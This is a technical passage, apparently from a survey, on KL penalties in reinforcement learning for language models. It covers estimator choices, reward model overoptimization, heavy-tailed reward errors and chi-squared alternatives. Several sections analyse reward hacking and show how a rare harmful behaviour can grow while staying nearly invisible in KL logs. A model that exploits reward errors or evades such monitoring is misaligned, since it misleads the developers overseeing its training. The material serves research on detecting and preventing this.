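In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah and colleagues compared placements of the KL estimate by how well the trained models performed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same MATH problems, with the base model as the reference, five responses per prompt, and β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by a standard deviation.

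Training was stable with k3 in the loss and with k1 in the reward. With k1 in the loss, it was unstable at some values of β on both models. With k3 in the reward, it collapsed partly or completely at every value. The gradient from k3 in the reward is biased, and in the three-token table this bias makes the penalty push the policy away from the reference.

They then compared the two stable versions on two in-domain mathematics tests and three out-of-domain tests of college physics, chemistry and biology. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward did better on all of them.

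| Average relative gain of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

The gains are relative, so a 6.21% gain on a score of 60% would be less than four points. Whether the gain is larger inside or outside the training domain also differs between the two models, which weakens any claim that the correct gradient mainly helps outside it. Smaller β gave higher scores whether the KL term was in the reward or the loss, so part of the gap could come from k1 in the reward being a weaker penalty at the same β. Shah and colleagues also measured the opposite-direction KL and the entropy of the policies, but neither explained the gap.

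A further experiment put the estimate in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct for k1 and k3. On Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.1, all three versions with a correct gradient (k1 in the reward, k1 in both places, and k3 in both places) beat k3 in the loss on every test. The best in-domain result came from k1 in the reward, and the best out-of-domain result came from k3 in both places. This is the paper's strongest evidence that k3 in the loss does worse because half of the gradient is missing, not because of k3 itself.

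Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty does not always help. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best. The penalty helped when the sampler generating the text was several updates behind the trainer. On Countdown, training without a penalty was unstable, and both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilized it at β = 0.005.

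### Why the reward placement can fail in GRPO

Moving k1 into the reward is not a safe fix for GRPO itself. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao and colleagues tried this on three Qwen3 models, and all three runs collapsed. They attribute the collapse to dividing by the group's standard deviation.

If all eight responses to a prompt are correct, plain GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, because every reward equals the mean. With the KL penalty in the reward, the rewards differ only in KL, and dividing by their standard deviation scales those differences to unit variance. If the summed k1 has a standard deviation of 2 nats, a response 2 nats above the mean gets an advantage of −1, whether β is 0.001 or 0.5. At β = 0.001, the penalty on that prompt is 500 times stronger than the developer intended.

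RLOO has no such division, which is probably why the same placement was stable for Shah and colleagues. Yao and colleagues keep GRPO's scoring of the rewards, then subtract from each token's advantage β times the sum of k1 from that token to the end of the response. This also restores the effect on later tokens. The table gives the percentage of AIME 2025 competition problems that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

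| Model | No KL | KL in the loss | KL after scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

The ordinary loss penalty was the best choice at 4B but worse than no penalty at 30B. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the standard deviations are two to four points, so the 1.7B row is weak evidence. The larger gaps are less likely to be noise, but they favor different settings for different models.

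### Same β, different strength

Liu and colleagues compared the estimators as losses in GRPO. They trained 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5-Math models on about 7,300 mathematics prompts, with eight responses per prompt, fresh samples for every update and β = 0.5 throughout. The table gives the 7B model's average scores on mathematics tests and on general reasoning tests.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
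|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| GRPO, no KL | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| GRPO, k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| GRPO, k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| GRPO, k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 |

The k1 run scored about the same as the run without a penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. But late in training, the 7B policy trained with k1 suddenly drifted further from the reference than the unpenalised one, probably because the penalty added noise.

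Of the two working penalties, k2 held the policy closer to the reference and gave steadier rewards, while k3 scored slightly higher. Compared with no penalty, both lowered the 7B model's mathematics score by at least ten points and its general reasoning score by more than half. The 1.5B model showed the same pattern, scoring 31.3 in mathematics without a penalty, 24.0 with k2 and 24.1 with k3.

The result reflects the setting β = 0.5 more than the choice between k2 and k3. For tokens that the policy overuses, k3 has a smaller coefficient than k2, so at the same β its penalty is weaker and the policy can learn more. Deciding which is better would require testing each with several values of β and comparing them at equal drift from the reference model, as in the reward-against-KL curves of Tang and Munos.

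The effective strength of β varies between prompts within one GRPO run. With rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation puts correct and incorrect answers 2 units apart when half the responses are correct, and about 10 units apart when 1% are. The same KL penalty therefore has about a fifth of the weight, relative to the reward, on the harder prompt. One recipe also gives different numbers in TRL, verl and Open-R1 because each averages the loss differently by default, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models.

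### Correcting for reused samples

When GRPO makes several updates on one batch, its policy term uses the ratio w = π/π_old to correct for the samples having been generated by an earlier policy, π_old. Its KL term lacks this correction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues identified the omission in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) and proposed w × k3 as the corrected term.

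The correction also changes the direction of the penalty. Because w contains the current policy, the program differentiates both factors:

∇(w × k3) = w × k3 × ∇log π + w × (1 − r) × ∇log π = w × log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π.

The first term is the sampling part that k3 in the loss lacked, and the sum is the correct per-token gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). This holds even on the first update, when w is 1 for every token. In the earlier table, the coefficient at a policy probability of 0.01 changes from −24 to −3.2. If the code treats w as a constant, the first term disappears and the gradient is again that of the opposite-direction KL.

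DeepSeek used the weighted form in a later model, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). According to this technical report, the original k3 produced very large updates on tokens that were much less likely under the policy than under the reference model, and the noise from these updates accumulated and degraded the samples. The report says the correction led to stable convergence, and that some domains, such as mathematics, can do better with a weak penalty or none.

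There is little evidence for the correction by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several of their own methods, and the best reached 52.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 40.6% for GRPO. But that method also used a different clipping rule and a reference model that followed the policy, so the gain may have other causes. The weighted loss is also still computed per token, and Yao and colleagues stress that no weight of this kind restores the effect on later tokens.

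*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) recommends putting the KL in the reward until libraries ship the weighted version. The experiments of Shah and colleagues agree with this for RLOO and PPO. For GRPO, the three collapsed Qwen3 runs suggest subtracting the KL only after dividing by the standard deviation.

### Bug or usable design

Researchers agree on the algebra but disagree about how to describe k3 when it is used in the loss. Tang and Munos call it a bug, because developers who wanted one KL direction accidentally got the other. Zhang and colleagues consider both directions legitimate if the weights match the chosen objective. Liu and colleagues call it a biased approximation, but allow that its weaker constraint on probable tokens might help in some cases.

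Training results are mixed. The correct gradient consistently did better in the runs of Shah and colleagues, but in Zhang and Ba's search experiments, deliberately penalising KL(π_ref‖π) did better than penalising KL(π‖π_ref) without its extra term. A developer who wants the policy to keep the reference's variety can reasonably choose KL(π_ref‖π), but estimating it with k3 on the policy's own samples is noisy because the policy rarely draws the tokens that matter most. A sum over the vocabulary gives the same per-token gradient without that noise.

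### Reading a "KL loss" curve

Many programs log the penalty term as a "KL loss". With k3, the curve estimates KL(π‖π_ref) while the optimiser reduces KL(π_ref‖π), so the curve can rise even when the optimiser is reducing its own objective. Suppose the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001, and the policy gives them 0.9, 0.01 and 0.09. One step of size 0.1 on the k3 loss lowers KL(π_ref‖π) from 1.66 to 1.62 on average, but raises KL(π‖π_ref) from 1.10 to 1.11. The step moves probability away from A, partly to C, which the reference almost never produces.

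With k1 in the loss, the curve is a valid estimate of the KL on fresh samples, but the term's expected gradient is zero, so it doesn't push the KL down at any β. k2 gives the correct gradient, but its curve is a biased estimate of the KL.

Curves from different runs may not measure the same quantity. In the 1.5B experiments of Liu and colleagues, the difference in log-probability between policy and reference reached about 0.01 without a penalty and stayed below 0.001 with a k2 or k3 penalty. The "KL loss" curves showed the opposite order, reaching at most about 0.00006 without a penalty and up to about 0.001 with one. The runs probably logged different formulas or scalings under the same name.

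Drift curves can be compared between placements of the KL term only if they are logged separately from the loss, without the β factor, and with the same estimator in every run.

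## Reward against KL in training on human preferences

When a policy trains against a reward model, its KL to the reference rises as its score improves. Early work fixed the allowed KL in advance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 models to continue passages from novels in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. People chose the best of four candidate texts, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO then maximised that model's score with a KL penalty in the reward.

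### A target KL and an adjustable β

The labellers in the style tasks judged only style, so the KL penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent. Without it, a policy rewarded for positive sentiment wrote broken strings such as "easily easily easily".

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β during training:

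e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 11, β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the clipping applies and β rises by 2%, the maximum per adjustment. At that rate, β takes 35 adjustments to double. The targets were 10 nats for happy continuations, 6 for descriptive ones, and 8 for a test that used a sentiment classifier in place of people. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.42 nats per token, about 200 times the 0.002 nats per token in the earlier long-response example. For summaries, the team fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

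Once a controller that adjusts β has brought the KL to its target, the KL stays there whether or not training is going well, so β becomes the informative number. For the best policy at a given KL, β equals the reward gained per additional nat, which follows from the exp(reward/β) formula. If β keeps rising while the KL is flat, the policy is probably gaining more reward at the same KL. This could be learning or exploitation of the reward model, and someone has to read the policy's outputs to find out which.

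Adaptive β has since become less common. Lambert reports that developers who still use a penalty now mostly keep β small and fixed, and that Hugging Face removed the controller when it rewrote TRL.

### Best-of-n as a scale for nats

Best-of-n sampling gives a feel for what a nat buys. A program draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. No weights change, but the kept responses follow a new distribution, and its KL to the reference is at most

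log n − (n − 1)/n.

If all responses are ranked by score and u is the share of the reference model's probability at or below a given response, then keeping the best of n samples makes that response about n × u^(n−1) times as probable. The log of this factor is log n + (n − 1) × log u. Since log u averages −1/n over the kept responses, the KL divergence from the reference model is about log n − (n − 1)/n.

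The formula log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model, though many papers treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as with long texts. If the reference has just two equally likely responses, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases. The paper also proves that the best of n responses beats a new sample from the reference at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

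The last two columns below are calculations that assume scores are normally distributed under the reference model. Scores are in units of their standard deviation under the reference. Under that assumption, a policy with a KL of K nats can raise the average score by at most √(2K).

| n | KL at most (nats) | Win rate at most | Average gain in score | Largest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
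| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | 4.27 | 4.47 |

By this scale, the KL targets of 6, 8 and 10 nats in the GPT-2 experiments allowed as much selection as picking the best of about 1,100, 8,100 and 60,000 continuations, respectively. That is a lot of selection to base on a reward model trained on a few thousand human choices.

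### Where true reward peaks

Measuring how people rate a policy at many points in a training run would take a huge number of human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by replacing the human judges with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score it called the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao et al. trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold reward of the result.

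One prompt in Gao and colleagues' paper was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 responses, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results on single prompts are noisy, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve. The gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The paper calls this decline overoptimization.

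They plotted reward against d = √KL and found that two formulas fit, one for each method:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b (written α and β in the paper, but β here means the penalty coefficient) depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first and b how soon it starts to decline. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then held up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

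Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For various multiples of the KL where the gold reward peaks, the next table gives the reward as a share of its peak, calculated from the two formulas alone.

| KL, relative to the KL at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
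| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 8 | −234% | −11% |

More than half of the achievable gain in reward comes by the time KL reaches a tenth of its value at the reward peak. Stopping at a quarter of the peak's KL loses 15% to 25% of the gain, while continuing to four times the peak's KL loses 39% with reinforcement learning and all of it with best-of-n. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is should therefore err towards too little KL.

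The peak in quality is not visible in an ordinary training log. Without a penalty, the KL in these PPO runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d increased at a steady rate before, at and after the peak, and the proxy reward kept rising too. Detecting the peak requires a separate measurement of quality, by people or by a better model.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between proxy and gold reward. The first is that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise. Selecting on the proxy then selects partly on the noise, so only a fixed share of the proxy's gain carries over to the gold reward. This slows the gold reward's growth but can't reverse it. The second is that the proxy is systematically wrong on text unlike its training data. The gold reward can fall only in this case. For example, if longer answers were always better in the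 training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

A KL budget found in one run can carry over to a policy of a different size, but not to a different proxy reward model or optimisation method. In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same proxy, reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL. With a larger proxy, or one trained on more data, true reward began to decline at a higher KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so the paper advises against comparing optimisation methods by KL.

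### What a KL penalty changed

All the PPO runs above had a penalty coefficient of zero. Gao and colleagues also varied the coefficient in one experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A higher coefficient made the KL level off sooner and raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which looks like an improvement in the log. But the gold reward at a given KL did not measurably change, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

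If that holds generally, a KL penalty or a target KL can stop the policy at a chosen KL but doesn't improve the text at that KL. The plot of proxy reward against KL, which many papers use to compare methods, would then overstate the benefit of a penalty.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper uses GPT-4's verdicts as the gold reward and finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. Correcting the objective for length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require an explicit reward model.

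### How the budget grows with preference data

The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons help, but found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows as

√min(log M, K).

If true rewards are normal, a policy with a KL of K nats from the reference model can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy that learns only from them can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt. If a share p of all responses suits a given prompt, the gain is at most √(2 log(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations. Beyond a KL of about log(pM) nats, the policy becomes more selective without any guidance from the data.

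To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, with M from 600 to 300,000. They then applied best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and took the peak gold reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(log M) when simulated noise flipped a third of the labels. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the peak grows slowly with M than that it grows as √(log M).

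On this account, ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. The law doesn't determine the total, because p is unknown. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 nats if every response suits every prompt and 5.7 nats if one in a thousand does. The experiments also selected or reweighted samples from the reference instead of training a policy, and the 2022 paper found that this uses much less KL than PPO.

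### Heavy-tailed reward errors

All these curves show average behaviour over prompts. They don't guarantee that a policy with a low KL is safe, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some rewards no such guarantee exists.

Their result depends on the tail of the reward distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, as with stock market returns. They prove that if the reward on the reference model's responses is heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average reward above that level and a KL below that limit. A second theorem extends this from abstract distributions to language models.

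The proof constructs a policy by raising the probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t, while keeping relative probabilities the same among responses above t and among those below it. The average reward rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of responses now scores more than t. The KL divergence from the reference model is about c/t × log(r), where r is the ratio of c/t to the reference model's probability of scoring above t. If the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, log(r) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

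For example, a reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1 has a standard deviation of 0.87, calculated here from the definitions.

| Threshold t | Reference's probability above t | Policy's probability above t | KL (nats) | Gain in average reward | Largest gain if the reward were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 1% | 0.082 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
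| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.01% | 0.0031 | 150 | 0.07 |

In the last row, the average reward rises by 150 while the KL is too small to distinguish from zero in a training log. If the huge scores are reward model errors, true quality hasn't improved, because 99.99% of responses are as good as before and the rest may be worthless.

With light-tailed rewards, a small KL allows only a small gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

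The paper argues that a target KL would not help in the heavy-tailed case. Once the average reward is high, a policy held at a fixed KL can gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, but it must then either exploit less often or accept lower quality elsewhere. Lowering quality sacrifices less reward. This argument rests on a toy model, and the theorems show only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. The paper considers it more likely that reward and KL would both grow than that KL would shrink to zero.

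### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences were close to normally distributed, and Starling's scores on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were too. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

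Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the team also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Selecting among ordinary responses would raise average reward far more for the same KL.

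Both models' rewards therefore looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about this failure. But the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward is strong evidence, though not proof, of light-tailed error.

If the reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, true reward should never fall, yet it fell in the gold-reward experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the error must depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model is accurate on unusually good and unusually bad responses but makes normally distributed errors with mean zero on middling ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors, so strong selection on the score returns quality to average. This happens even though the errors are light-tailed and average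 zero at every level of quality.

In one of the GPT-2 runs, a bug flipped the sign of the reward while training still held the policy close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. Without the constraint to stay close to natural language, Ziegler and colleagues would have expected gibberish. They were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

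### A new behaviour in one response in a hundred

A policy can also pick up a harmful habit without any extreme reward. The figures here are again calculated from the definitions, not measured on a model. Take the earlier case of a behaviour that training raises from one response in a million to 1%, and let all other responses keep their relative probabilities. The KL is

0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats per response.

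Raising a behaviour's frequency from one in a million to 1% requires at least 0.08 nats of KL, less than half the KL of picking the better of two samples. Starting from one in a billion would add only 0.07 nats, because the minimum KL depends on the log of the starting frequency. The final frequency matters much more, and raising the behaviour from one in a million to 10% would require 1.06 nats.

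A batch of 100 responses often misses the behaviour altogether.

| Responses showing the behaviour, out of 100 | Probability | k1 | k3, applied to whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | −0.010 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.174 | 0.164 |

In more than a third of batches, k1 is slightly negative, since each ordinary response is now 1% less probable under the policy. In those batches k3 is almost zero, and the policy would seem unchanged to someone reading the log.

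Ordinary drift makes the change even harder to detect. With the earlier figures of 8 nats per response and a standard deviation of 4, a team would need about 10,000 responses before an extra 0.08 nats amounted to two standard errors. The largest k1 in each batch can reveal the change better than the mean. A response with the new behaviour has a log-ratio of 9.2 nats, which stands out if ordinary responses stay within a nat or two of zero, but not if they already average 8.

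The penalty is weak here as well. At β = 0.05, a response with the new behaviour incurs a penalty of 9.2 × 0.05 = 0.46 units of reward, so any exploit that scores half a point above ordinary answers still increases the net reward at a frequency of 1%. Gao and colleagues warned more generally that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could change behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

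### Chi-squared penalties

Two groups have proposed replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared divergence, which penalises new behaviour much more strongly. Their version is the average of π/π_ref − 1 under the policy. The variance of k3 depends on the chi-squared divergence in the opposite direction, which grows when the policy drops text that the reference model produces. The KL averages the log of the probability ratio, which is 9.2 for a response that the policy makes 10,000 times more probable, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. In the example above, the KL is 0.082 and the chi-squared divergence is 100.

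Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive the penalty from a definition of a reasonable proxy. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have some positive correlation c on the reference model's own output. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. Measuring gains in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

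true gain ≥ (1/c) × [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) × chi-squared)].

A developer can't observe the true gain on the left side but can, in principle, estimate the right side. Suppose c = 0.9 and the scores are normal. For best-of-16, chi-squared is 7.3 and the proxy gain is 1.77, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.66. For best-of-64, chi-squared is 31 and the theorem no longer guarantees any gain, although the KL is only 3.2 nats. The policy with the new 1% behaviour would need a proxy gain of more than 4.4 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee any improvement.

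The experiments are less decisive than the theorem. Laidlaw and colleagues tested five settings, including RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward. The table shows each method's median true reward over five RLHF runs at its best penalty strength.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

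Each penalty prevented the collapse. The chi-squared penalty did 0.13 better than KL, a gap half as large as the spread between the KL runs, and its results varied less. The other four settings were simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world. In these, penalising drift in the states that the policy reached usually helped more than penalising drift in its choice of action at each step. The two kinds of drift are the same for a single written response, but the paper predicts that they will differ for models that act over many turns.

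In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) arrive at a chi-squared penalty through the theory of learning from fixed data. They argue that overoptimization is partly the algorithm's fault, because a better algorithm could learn more from the same preferences. In their analysis, the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy should depend on how well the data cover that policy, measured by the average of π/π_ref under π, which equals chi-squared plus one. With a KL penalty, the number can depend instead on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, and training may be drawn to that policy. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm in the objective so that a chi-squared penalty acts alongside the KL. They prove that the resulting policy competes with any policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes that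 a single hidden reward explains people's choices, and they show that no method can give the same guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), keeps the correlated-proxy assumption and builds a robust-optimisation method on it. Robust optimisation generally means training for the worst case the assumption allows.

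Heavy-tailed rewards let a policy greatly raise the average reward at a small KL, but not at a small chi-squared divergence, at least when the reward has a finite variance. By a standard inequality, a policy can raise the average reward by at most the reward's standard deviation times √chi-squared. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, where the KL was 0.003, chi-squared is 10^10. Kwa and colleagues suggest bounding the reward as an easier remedy, but warn that clipping can misrepresent the goal where large outcomes matter, as in trading.

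However, chi-squared penalises useful new behaviour as heavily as unwanted new behaviour. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the policy learns to solve it half the time, the KL is 2.8 nats and chi-squared is 249. A developer who wants training to produce new abilities would have to weaken the penalty until it also allowed much of the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

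Chi-squared divergence is also hard to measure. For two normal distributions with equal variances, it is e^(2 × KL) − 1, which is about 9 million at a KL of 8 nats. Nearly all of that comes from rare responses with very large probability ratios, which an ordinary batch doesn't contain. A chi-squared penalty may still be useful in training, but a chi-squared curve for whole responses would be even less reliable than the KL curve.

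## KL curves in long reasoning runs

With a learned reward model, as the KL to the reference grows, quality eventually falls while the score keeps rising. A program that checks a final answer is much harder to exploit, so training can usually continue further before this happens. Learning to reason also requires drift, because the policy has to produce solutions that the reference rarely generates. For these reasons, several teams stopped penalising the KL in 2025. Others kept a small penalty and updated the reference model to a later version of the policy during the run.

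### How much drift learning needs

If the reference solves a problem with probability p, a policy that always solves it has a KL of at least −log p nats per response, by the earlier formula for dropped responses. The table applies the earlier exp(reward/β) formula to a problem that the reference solves 10% of the time, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| β | Best policy's success rate | KL per response (nats) |
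|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 2.30 |

Below about β = 0.1, the penalty no longer limits the ideal policy, and most reasoning recipes set β to 0.005 or less. The ideal policy's divergence of 2.3 nats is only 0.0006 nats per token over a 4,000-token response. Real training probably drifts much further, because noisy updates also change wording that has no effect on the answer. A penalty this weak can only reduce that extra drift.

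### Dropping the penalty

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the argument that later recipes cite for not restricting divergence from the reference model. It argues in one paragraph that RLHF aims to align a model's behaviour without moving far from the starting model, but a model that learns long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from its start, so the restriction "is not necessary".

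"DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale" trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens and a reward of +1 or −1 for the final answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from near 0% to 50%, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's model trained from the same base. The policy almost never checked its earlier steps at the start of training, but later it began to check them and backtrack.

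The result shows that a long run can succeed without the KL penalty, but the paper doesn't test how the penalty would have affected the run. Its main comparison starts from plain GRPO at 30% accuracy and adds five other changes one at a time, the most effective of which raised accuracy from 42% to 50%. The published training curves show response length, reward, entropy (how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens) and the mean probability of the generated tokens, but not how far the policy drifted from the reference model.

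*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL term. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) reports that many recent works omit the term, and attributes this to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. But clipping doesn't limit total drift from the reference model over many updates. Removing the term also saves memory, because training no longer needs the reference model.

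*Kevin* (2025) compares runs with and without a KL penalty for a model trained to write and refine CUDA kernels (programs for NVIDIA chips) over several turns. During training, the model began to produce nonsensical, repetitive text. The team tried a penalty with β = 0.001, but the reward levelled off, and they concluded that the penalty slowed learning. Aggressively clipping the gradient norm kept training stable instead.

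*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports the largest set of comparisons, with mixed results. It tests three Qwen3 models on six mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2025, whose scores were given earlier, and scores all six the same way. For the 30B model, training without a penalty beat the usual penalty in the loss on all six benchmarks. The penalty did better on all six for the 4B model and on three for the 1.7B model. The paper's error bars come from resampling the evaluation attempts, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

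### Runs that collapsed without a penalty

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed on questions about spatial layout without the KL penalty, and that a coefficient of β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The paper suggests that the collapse may be due to the nature of these problems. Zhang and Ba also found that a small positive β was necessary to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights.

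In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the reward arrived only at the end of a task, and the error grew during training. The experiments trained models from scratch, so they had no earlier model to use as a reference. The KL penalty, with β = 0.04, measured divergence from the policy that had generated the current samples, so it limited the size of each step but not total drift.

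The formulas don't readily explain why β = 0.0001 should matter. GRPO's advantages are typically around 1 in size. For a token the policy overuses, k3 in the loss has a coefficient of at most 1, so the penalty is at most a ten-thousandth as strong as the reward signal. For a token the policy has nearly dropped, the penalty matches the reward signal only when the reference gives the token about 10,000 times the policy's probability. The penalty may matter because it always pulls a token's probability the same way, while the reward pushes a typical token up in some responses and down in others, and these pushes largely cancel.

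A stronger KL penalty doesn't guarantee stability. *ARMOR* (2026) used the best model so far as the reference and raised β to 0.1, but training still became unstable after a brief improvement. The paper attributes this to the direction of the KL, because KL(π‖π_ref) doesn't protect valid responses that the policy drops.

### Samples that lag behind the policy

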